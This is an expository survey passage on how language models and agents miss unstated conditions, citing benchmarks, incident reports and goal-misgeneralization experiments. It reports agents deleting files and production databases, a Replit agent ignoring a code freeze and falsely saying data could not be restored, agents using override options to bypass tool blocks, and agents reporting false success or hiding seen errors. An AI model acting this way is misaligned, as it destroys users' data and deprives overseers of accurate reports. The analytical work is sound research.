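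The most common silent failure is a missed indirect effect, as in the ramification problem. For example, a model slices raw chicken on a board and later uses the same unwashed board for salad vegetables. It tracked the chicken but not the bacteria, much as the robot with the teacup did not account for the spoon. The frame default alone would not prevent this. The planner also needs a rule that contamination spreads by contact. With that rule, the default treats the board as contaminated until somebody washes it.

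Language models also miss preconditions that recipes leave to common sense, such as washing dirty eggshells before cracking them. This only partly resembles the qualification problem, because McCarthy's obstacles were unusual, while dirty eggshells are common and do not stop the egg from cracking. A designer who knew about the risk would add a clean shell to the explicit preconditions, but the models leave it out, as recipe writers do.

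The models also left out steps needed after the dish was ready, such as turning off the oven. The assumption of inertia holds here, since an oven stays on until someone turns it off. A classical planner whose goal mentioned only the cake could correctly predict that the oven would still be on and leave it on. The omission is therefore in the goal, which should have included making the kitchen safe to leave.

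### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that recommends walking to the car wash to wash a car might lack the information that the car has to be there, or it might have it and fail to use it. More facts or training would help in the first case, but the second requires something that brings the fact up at the right moment.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question, with 20 trials for each version of the prompt. With no other instructions, the model recommended walking all 20 times. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. That question is leading, but it adds no new fact about cars. When the prompt said that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, the model was right in only 6 of 20 trials, so stating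 the facts of the situation was often not enough.

Sometimes a model states the relevant knowledge in its answer but doesn't use it. In one of Wunderlich's trials, the same model noted that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but then chose walking.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Their July 2026 benchmark contains 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water or fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that could lead the model to calculate a cost or a schedule. A correct answer points out that the task is impossible instead of giving a plan. The more numbers a request contained, the less often the models answered correctly.

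The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, answered correctly 54.8% of the time, up from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 reached 45.5%, against 41.2% for GPT-5.4, and eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed on while they were building the test, so these rates do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

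In many of the wrong answers, the model mentioned the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of cases, more often than it answered correctly (27.1%). The rate was 21.7% for GPT-5.5 and 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact alone, without the original task. Each model then answered correctly in more than 90% of the cases. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have.

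That conclusion is well supported for the cases Wu and colleagues retested, but the model had already mentioned the problem in those cases, so they were the easiest ones in which to show that it knew the relevant fact. Wu and colleagues did not retest the answers that gave the calculation without any objection, which made up 31.1% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 59.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Some of these may come from models that do not know the fact.

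Stating the missing condition in the question often helps. When Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%. This improvement does not distinguish between the two explanations, because the clause could have supplied information the model lacked or prompted it to use information it already had.

On balance, the experiments suggest that at least the more capable models miss simple physical conditions because they fail to use knowledge they already have. They can state the condition and reason from it as soon as something brings it up, so a prompt may be enough to make them consider it.

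### Prompts that make a model state its conditions

Jo's most successful single addition to the prompt was STAR, a method for answering job interview questions. Before giving its recommendation, the model had to describe the situation, the task, the action and then the result. With this addition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "drive" in 17 of 20 trials. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and in terms of the person in the three failures. A language model writes each word based on the words before it, so once it has written that the car must get to the car wash, the rest of the answer can depend on this.

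In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the ten-line STAR prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in all 100 trials and mentioned every time that the car had to be there. Jo then tested the same four steps inside the prompt of InterviewMate, a working interview-coaching product. That prompt had grown to more than 60 lines and included instructions to lead with specifics and keep answers short. The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

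A separate test suggests why. The model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, found that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. Jo concludes that the longer prompt made the model answer before it reasoned. This is plausible, because reasoning cannot influence words the model has already written. But Jo did not retest without the instruction to lead with specifics, so the prompt's length or something else in it may have been responsible. Both studies used a single question and models from one company, and the follow-up ran with extended thinking off.

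Li and colleagues had less success with similar prompts on their 100 pairs of questions. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model gave a statistically reliable improvement: DeepSeek R1 gained 4 points when told to break the goal into steps and resources. Telling GPT-5.4 to list conditions hardly changed its answers when the constraint applied, but when the constraint was absent, the model wrongly applied it about 5 points more often.

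Another prompt told the models to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied constraints that did not exist 31 points more often and was no better at noticing real ones.

Wu and colleagues report more encouraging results. All three of their prompts made the two models they tested much better at avoiding the traps. A general instruction to check first whether the task was feasible worked best. Requiring an explicit verdict on feasibility worked least well, perhaps because the models sometimes gave a perfunctory verdict and then ignored it. However, every task in this benchmark is impossible, so a model that became suspicious of all requests would also improve. To rule this out, the benchmark would need matching tasks that are possible.

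In *SIMMER*, the most effective prompt told the model to predict what each action would change, check for violated preconditions and hazards, and revise the action if necessary. With this prompt, the share of GPT-5.4's plans without errors rose from 13% to 54%, and its silent failures fell from 1.11 to 0.34 per plan. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by a similar amount, but Llama 3.3 70B's silent failures fell only from 1.09 to 0.92 per plan. The smaller model may lack some of the knowledge needed for these checks or be unable to apply it reliably over a long plan.

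The two parts of the prompt had different effects on GPT-5.4. Asking it only to predict changes reduced blocked actions from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left silent failures at 1.13. Asking it only to check for hazards halved the silent failures. The model therefore had to look for what might be wrong with the state of the kitchen, as well as follow that state more carefully.

Feedback from the simulator did not have this effect. When GPT-5.4 received an update after every step, in a common setup called ReAct that alternates reasoning with action, its blocked actions fell to 0.06 per plan, but its silent failures rose to 1.98. The updates did not include warnings of contamination, and the extra steps the model took to get around blocked actions created more chances for contamination.

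## Agents that act without checking the environment

A model answering the car wash question can draw only on its own knowledge, but an agent working on a computer can also list a folder, print a variable or count the rows in a table before relying on them. Since 2025, users have reported several agents that destroyed files or databases after skipping such a check.

### The folder that did not exist

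In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A news report based on his post-mortem, AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), describes a simple request. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. The agent correctly answered that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It then took these steps:

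| Step | What the agent took to be true | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Create the new folder | The folder exists | The command failed, so there was no folder |
| Move the first file into it | The file is in the folder | Windows gave the file the name meant for the folder |
| Move the second file | Both files are in the folder | The second file took the same name and replaced the first |
| Move the rest | All the files are in the folder | Only the last file survived |
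| List the old folder | The move is complete | The old folder was empty, but the files were gone |
| Try to undo the move | The files can be moved back | There was no folder to move them back from |

The damage came from how the Windows move command works. It puts the file inside the destination if that is an existing folder, but renames the file to the destination if nothing exists there. The agent's plan needed the folder to exist, but the command ran without it. This is a weak qualification, since each move was possible but did not have its usual effect.

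The first false assumption was that the command to create the folder had worked. The agent carried on without noticing the failure. Slashdot quotes its later guess that the command had probably failed silently, but the command may instead have returned an error that the agent overlooked.

Gupta pointed out that the agent never read back the result of its command. Listing the destination at that point would have shown that the folder did not exist. The same check after the first move would still have saved every file, because that move only renamed a file and each later move destroyed one.

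The agent did check the environment once. Vanlightly, who read the transcript, writes in *Remediation* that it listed the old folder, found no files and declared this stage of the work complete. That check could not show whether the work had succeeded, because the old folder would have been empty either way.

This reconstruction relies on Gupta's account and a transcript he published. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* (2025) therefore calls the transcript a "purported record".

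### A home directory and a shadow database

In July 2026, several developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, a lead developer of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, explained that most of the deletions happened when users had given the agent full access and were running it without automatic review of its actions or a sandbox to limit what it could touch (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model had tried to redefine the variable $HOME, which normally holds the path of the user's personal directory, to point to a temporary directory. It then deleted the personal directory by mistake.

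Sottiaux did not explain why the deletion reached the real directory. One possibility is that the variable had returned to its usual value. Some agents run each command in a new shell, the program that interprets commands, and a variable set in one shell does not carry over to the next:

```
first shell:    set HOME to /tmp/work
second shell:   delete $HOME       (HOME is /Users/anna again)
```

If this is what happened, the agent assumed the variable had kept its new value, and printing the variable before the deletion would have exposed the mistake.

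OpenAI's account is stronger evidence than a user's post, because the company investigated the reports and had no obvious reason to invent a fault in its own product. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare and promised a post-mortem. Techzine reports that Sottiaux considered the behaviour undesirable even when users had switched the protections off.

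But the explanation may not cover every complaint. *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, from it-daily, quotes a developer who wrote that GPT-5.6 had deleted an entire production database, the live one that customers use. Deleting a home directory would not normally do that, though the report of the database deletion rests on the developer's word.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal project on 28 July 2026. The developer had given it access and let it repair the database's structure on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma can do this by replaying the recorded history of changes in a disposable "shadow" database. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

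Will Madden, writing for Prisma, explains the result in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026): Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that the reset affected all 22 tables. Prisma rebuilt the structure from an outdated history, so two tables missing from that history disappeared altogether. A few minutes later, the agent stopped to assess the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

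The details of the loss come from the developer's Reddit post. The mechanism is better supported, because Prisma's own account confirms it. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi, a user of another hosting service, also describes losing every table after passing the address of a live database to the same command.

It is less clear what the agent believed. Antipov writes that it mistook the live database for a temporary one, but it may have known that the database was live and not known that Prisma would wipe it. Counting the registered users might have revealed the first mistake but not the second. To avoid the second, the agent needed to read Prisma's documentation, which warns against using the same address for both databases. Either way, the plan was safe only if the database was disposable, and the agent did not check this in time.

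### Requirements an agent could have discovered

Public incidents are a poor guide to how often agents skip a check, because nobody reports the uneventful cases. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a request and a list of things it can act on, but it has to take separate actions to find out their current state. Each scenario contains requirements that the user doesn't state but the agent can discover. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone according to written rules.

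In one scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's AirPods. The phone is set to stereo, with the balance shifted to the right ear. An agent that only connects the AirPods gets a success message, but the two people will not hear the podcast equally well. GPT-5 passed this scenario by reading the audio settings, switching to mono and centring the balance.

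The instructions for generating scenarios required wrong actions to succeed without any warning. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%, and the weakest model, Gemma 3n E4B, in 4.9%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 runs in which the agent met some requirements and could have discovered the others. Agents often acted on the initial situation without looking for context, such as a conflicting appointment. They also switched on a feature without the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

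These percentages do not estimate failure rates in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and the agents could not ask the user questions. The models tested are also older than the strongest ones of late 2026. A failed scenario alone does not show whether the agent never looked, or looked and did not use what it found.

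### One reservation or two

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, recorded whether agents checked the environment before acting. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The request assumes that only one reservation matches the name. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act on such an assumption only if it has seen that the assumption is true, the user has settled the question, or it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

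They tested this with 16 tasks, each ending in an action that could not be undone, and varied what the search returned. The main group consisted of 36 models from many companies. They also ran three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, on selected conditions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead:

| What the search returns | Earlier models | Newest models |
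|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search gave a count of two, the agent could see the second record by searching again. The earlier models rarely acted in runs where they opened that record, but acted in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't. This does not prove that looking prevented the mistake, since a careful agent may be more likely both to look and to hold back. A test on gpt-oss-120b provides better evidence. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased how often it opened the second record from under 10% of runs to over 90%. At high effort, it acted in under 5% of runs with two records but still acted in nearly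 all runs with one.

Most of the earlier models could report the count when asked about it separately, but most of those models still acted in at least a quarter of runs. As with the car wash, they often failed to use a fact they could report.

The newest models always opened a second record when the search had counted it. But when a second record existed and the search gave no sign of it, they acted almost as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every available lookup gives the same results in both situations, an agent that has not asked the user anything must act equally often in both.

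Realistic tools can leave out a fact that an agent needs, even when the agent checks. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose lookup tool returns only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

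### When the user states the assumption

A user may also give the agent false information that it would otherwise have assumed. In another set of tasks from Zhao and colleagues, the user asked an agent to deactivate Maria Gonzalez's account and said she was not assigned to any project, but her record showed that she was.

The false statement made the models less likely to act. In tests of 27 earlier models that reliably acted when the statement was true, the models deactivated the account, or did the equivalent in other tasks, in 28% of runs with the false statement and 67% of runs with no statement. They also checked the projects or other linked items about three times as often when the user had mentioned them. Stating the condition apparently led the models to compare it with the record.

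In the reservation tasks, however, agents acted in 78% of runs when the user said there was only one reservation and the search counted two, up from 65% without the false statement. These figures cover 18 earlier models that reliably acted when there really was only one record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier models check a statement about the record they are about to change, but accept a statement about other records unless those are in view. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of tasks also differ in wording and subject. The newest models never acted on a false statement that a record had nothing linked to it.

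### Reporting success that did not happen

An agent that does not check its work may also report that it is finished when it is not. Advani (2026) calls this "false success" in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Advani looked for it in 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench, by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark checks the database at the end of each run, so Advani could compare the agent's closing message with the result.

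The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of these. These false claims made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. They occurred in about 6% of all runs. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

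The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which made false claims easier to expose. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because there was just one set of tasks of this kind, with only 15 false successes.

Advani found a higher rate of false success reports in older models on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday applications. Agents reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they reported an outcome. This excludes agents whose design made them always report success.

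Asking a second model to read the run does not reliably catch these errors. Advani tried five models as judges, with several prompts. The best scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones on tau2-bench, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages, and even giving them the full task specification did not help.

Some of these cases are not background assumptions. In the false successes on AppWorld, the agent typically made many requests to read data and none to change it. An agent that never tried to make a payment has left out a step or made a claim without any basis, rather than assumed that the payment went through.

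An agent can also misreport a failure it has seen. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models an explicit error and found that they still reported success in 22.8% of responses under ordinary instructions. Three of the models did this mostly in scenarios that forced a choice or encouraged concealment, and almost never with neutral prompts. Checking the environment again would not have helped, because these models had already received the error.

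*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. It had uploaded the work to a branch in the main repository, but the pull request (the proposal awaiting review) was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy. None of the tests checked which branch the pull request was linked to.

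### How one false belief spreads

A planner predicts each state of the world from the one before, so if the first action fails and the agent doesn't notice, every later prediction starts from a false state. The agent can correct the error only by observing the environment, and an agent that follows the sleeping dog strategy has no reason to do so.

A language-model agent doesn't have to calculate states this way, but its record of earlier commands and their results serves a similar purpose. Gemini CLI assumed the folder existed and chose each move on that basis. Because of the same false belief, it took the empty old folder as a sign of success and, when Gupta asked it to undo the work, searched for his files in the folder it had never created.

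Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured this effect by changing the record and the world separately. They stopped an agent on AppWorld just after it had changed a database. They then either kept the change or removed it, and made the record show either success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over from there, in 1,040 runs covering 65 types of task. The table gives the share of runs in which they completed the whole task:

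| | Change is in the database | Change is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Record shows success | 48.9% | 28.5% |
| Record shows failure | 38.5% | 45.4% |

When the change was missing, a false record of success reduced completion by 17 percentage points. The models did not always rely on this record and repeated the request in 53% of these runs, compared with 10% when the change was present. In tasks where the step added a database entry, a false record of failure led Claude Sonnet 5 to add a duplicate in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the record correctly showed success.

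Some of the difference may come from the wording of the messages. The failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was the application's ordinary reply.

In a second experiment, agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or venue in each square. In 319 situations where an agent had made a wrong entry, Pakhomov and colleagues left the entry in place but altered the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value. The models that took over got 44% of the next few entries right, compared with 50% when the record was left alone. About two thirds of this loss was in squares that the altered record did not concern, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for it. Models that were given a truthful note about the mistake got 66% right, compared with 51% for a note that contained no information.

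Neither experiment measures how often an agent's record is false in normal use, because the researchers chose the situations. All 72 successful database changes in their original AppWorld runs had really taken place. But in 393 of the 1,074 grid-task runs in which the agent declared the work finished, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent had received confirmation of setting. The confirmation was accurate, but it meant only that the grid had accepted the value. An agent that took it as evidence of a correct answer was assuming something it had not checked.

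### Disobedience and lack of skill

Some destructive actions look like failures to check the environment but have a different cause. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database. As Vanlightly recounts, Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything because of a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes. The agent did not need to discover the freeze, because Lemkin had told it. Its failure was not following his instruction, whether it forgot the instruction or overrode it.

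Madden describes a related problem with database tools that block a dangerous command but name the option that overrides the block. Agents often use that option. The failure is not silent, because the agent has seen a warning and acted against it.

An agent may also not know how to do something. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on a Google forum, a user of the coding agent Antigravity reported losing the contents of a hard drive. The user quotes the agent's explanation that it had written a deletion command incorrectly, and that Windows had interpreted a stray character as the root of the drive. If that explanation is right, the agent's mistake was writing the wrong command, not misjudging the state of the computer.

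Calling this error a false assumption about what the command meant would leave the idea of a background assumption explaining nothing, because any mistake can be described that way. A useful test for a background assumption is whether the same commands would have been right if some condition in the environment had been different. Gemini CLI's moves would have worked if the folder had existed, and Claude Opus 5's comparison would have been harmless if the address had belonged to a disposable database. But no ordinary state of a hard drive would make it right to delete everything on it, and no state of Lemkin's database would have made the deletion consistent with his instruction.

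The test classifies individual steps, and a single incident can contain several kinds of failure. After deleting Lemkin's database, the Replit agent told him it was impossible to restore the earlier version. He tried anyway and got his data back.

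## Goal misgeneralization: what the experiments found

Gemini CLI destroyed Anuraag Gupta's files while trying to move them as he had asked. In goal misgeneralization, an agent instead works skilfully towards something nobody asked for, even though its training rewarded the right thing. The clearest evidence for this comes from small neural networks that learned to play simple games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward.

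### Competent behaviour with the wrong aim

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define it for an agent that trains on a reward R, the intended objective, and then moves to a different environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of R there because it still acts capably but appears to be optimizing a different reward, R′, which they call its behavioural objective.

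In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent scores badly on it in a new situation. This excludes failures caused by a badly specified reward, where an agent can behave badly and still score well. For example, a backup agent rewarded only for empty folders would get the maximum reward for deleting photographs while the disk was unmounted.

The definition also excludes loss of competence, where an agent gets stuck or acts at random. To distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. If the agent is pursuing some reward, the path has probability p_agt(τ), averaged over the possible rewards. If the agent is a "device" following a fixed rule from observations to actions, the path has probability p_dev(τ), averaged over the possible rules. Goal misgeneralization requires that the agent receive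 a low reward and that p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average.

They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a 400-square grid. It gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-directed agent was responsible for paths that led straight to where the goal had been in training, and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the games themselves they looked for a plausible R′ that fitted the behaviour.

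*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. The model must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would make it perform well. Its behaviour must fit some other goal instead of the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal, so it doesn't settle whether the model has a wrong goal or a false assumption.

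Correct training can leave the goal undetermined because different goals can recommend the same action in every training situation. In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns how Alice books flights from two of her past choices. It gives each flight a score by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that reproduce her choices. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2:

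| Flight offered | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First list: cost 7, non-stop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| First list: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First list: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second list: cost 8, non-stop, night | **−11** | **10** |
| Second list: cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second list: cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

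Both sets of weights give the highest score to the same flight in each list, so the assistant reproduces Alice's choices perfectly. Each list contained only one non-stop flight, and her strong dislike of stops determined her choice. Suppose a new list offers two non-stop flights, one by day at a cost of 3 and one by night at a cost of 9. Alice would take the day flight (a score of −3 against −12), but the assistant books the night flight (11 against 3).

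### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

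The agent did collect some coins, because a coin often lies on its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained a similar agent, which got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 new levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The agent may have been slightly attracted to the coin, or it may only have survived longer. Shah and colleagues have better evidence. When they made the coin invisible to an agent they had trained, its average reward hardly changed, so it must have been getting most of its coins by accident.

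Instead of learning to run to the end, the agent might have learned to head for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times that it reached the wall. But their training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. So the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

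During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Running right therefore earned as much reward as looking for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

### An expert and an anti-expert

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that other researchers had trained for a different purpose. The agent moved around a landscape with coloured spheres and had to visit them in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It was rewarded for each correct sphere and penalized for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner was sometimes present and visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

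Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, repeatedly collecting negative rewards, and its total was well below zero. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually get 0 or 1, so the agent's skill at navigating the obstacles made the result worse. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence and does much less damage.

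The agent could also have noticed the problem from its past rewards, which were among its inputs. After the first penalty, it would have been sensible to stop following the partner and explore. But whenever a partner was present in training, following it had always been right.

The same pattern appears in several other tasks from the two groups. In one, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, but needs a key to open each one. In another, it earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Shah and colleagues also gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then works out a sum.

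| Task | What held in training | What changed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin was at the right-hand end | The coin could be anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Spheres | The partner knew the right order | The partner went to wrong spheres | Followed the partner |
| Keys and chests | There were twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
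| Apples and monsters | Monsters were nearly always around | The agent had destroyed them | Went on collecting shields and got fewer apples |
| Sums | Every example had two unknowns | There were no unknowns | Asked "What's 6?" before answering |

An agent can break a pattern it relies on just by doing well at its task. In the task with monsters, the environment was the same in training and testing, but training episodes lasted 25 steps and the test lasted 200. The longer test gave the agent time to destroy the monsters, after which shields were no longer useful.

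These experiments don't show how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it, and they call for studies of how often it occurs when nobody is trying to cause it.

### Varying what used to be fixed

The most direct remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents on mixtures of levels. When only 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agent ran past moved coins much less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they placed the coin at a random point in the last 20% of every training level. This was enough to make the agent look for coins anywhere in a level, including parts where it had never seen one. In recordings on the accompanying page, *coinrun videos*, the agent trained in the usual way dodges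 everything, reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, while the other agent gets the coin.

Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear in a small region around the corner and gradually enlarged it. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, long after location had stopped being reliable. In the monster game, longer training episodes solved the problem, because agents trained in 100-step episodes experienced what happens after the monsters are gone.

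All these remedies depend on someone knowing what to vary. Moving the coin is easy once designers know that its position matters. But Shah and colleagues point out that a training environment always has many fixed features, such as the absence of a major war, and that designers often fail to include the relevant variety even in image classification. The designer's list of things to vary is then incomplete, like the agent's list of doubts, and she can randomize everything on it and still leave out the regularity that later stops holding.

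### Keeping more than one reward in play

Another approach accepts that training has left the goal undetermined and tries to find out which goals remain possible. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation):

1. The agent trains as usual, with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. It explores 50 levels with moved coins and records what it sees, without receiving any reward.
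3. ACE compares these images with those from training and produces two candidate rewards that both fit the training data. In this case, one rewards reaching the right-hand end and the other rewards getting the coin.
4. A person sees one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the one that shows the intended goal. This choice between two options is one bit of information.
5. The agent trains briefly in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

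A "prudent" version leaves out the human choice and maximizes the average of the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that just moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.4% |
| ACE agent with one bit of information | 71.7% |

Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agent also turned back for coins it had passed. This is good evidence that it was pursuing the coin, although it failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

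Without any help, the prudent version gained about half as much over the ordinary agent. It has an advantage in CoinRun, where looking for the coin often involves moving right. Averaging would help much less with the anti-expert, because an agent cannot both follow it and visit the spheres in the right order.

It is hard to judge how widely the method would work, because ACE is a proprietary algorithm and the paper reports on only one game. The agent also needed to see the new levels before the test, and the person in step 4 can choose correctly only if the intended goal is one of the candidates.

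### Training on the worst levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for a training method that finds the revealing situations automatically. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can perform perfectly on a substitute goal but badly on the true one. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, and a maze is distinguishing if the cheese is elsewhere.

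Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training stops when it is close to the best result, so if "close" means within 0.01, it may end with this mouse. The first theorem generalizes this example. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and ε be how far below the optimum training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy that training could end with pursues the substitute goal perfectly and does badly once distinguishing levels become common. The theorem proves only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which policies the network learns most easily.

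The alternative is to minimize regret, which is how much the policy π loses on a level θ compared with the best possible policy:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

Here V is the expected reward. An adversary chooses the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese far from the corner, where the mouse may get no reward. By the second theorem, if training gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the policy is within ε of the best reward on any mixture of levels from the same space, so the bound no longer depends on the share α.

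Practical methods only approximate this adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them. One stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them, and the other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. They used three maze games and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training went wrong in two of the games until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, and in the third until about 1%. In CoinRun, the smallest nonzero share that Langosco and colleagues tried was 2%, which would not have been enough in two of these maze games.

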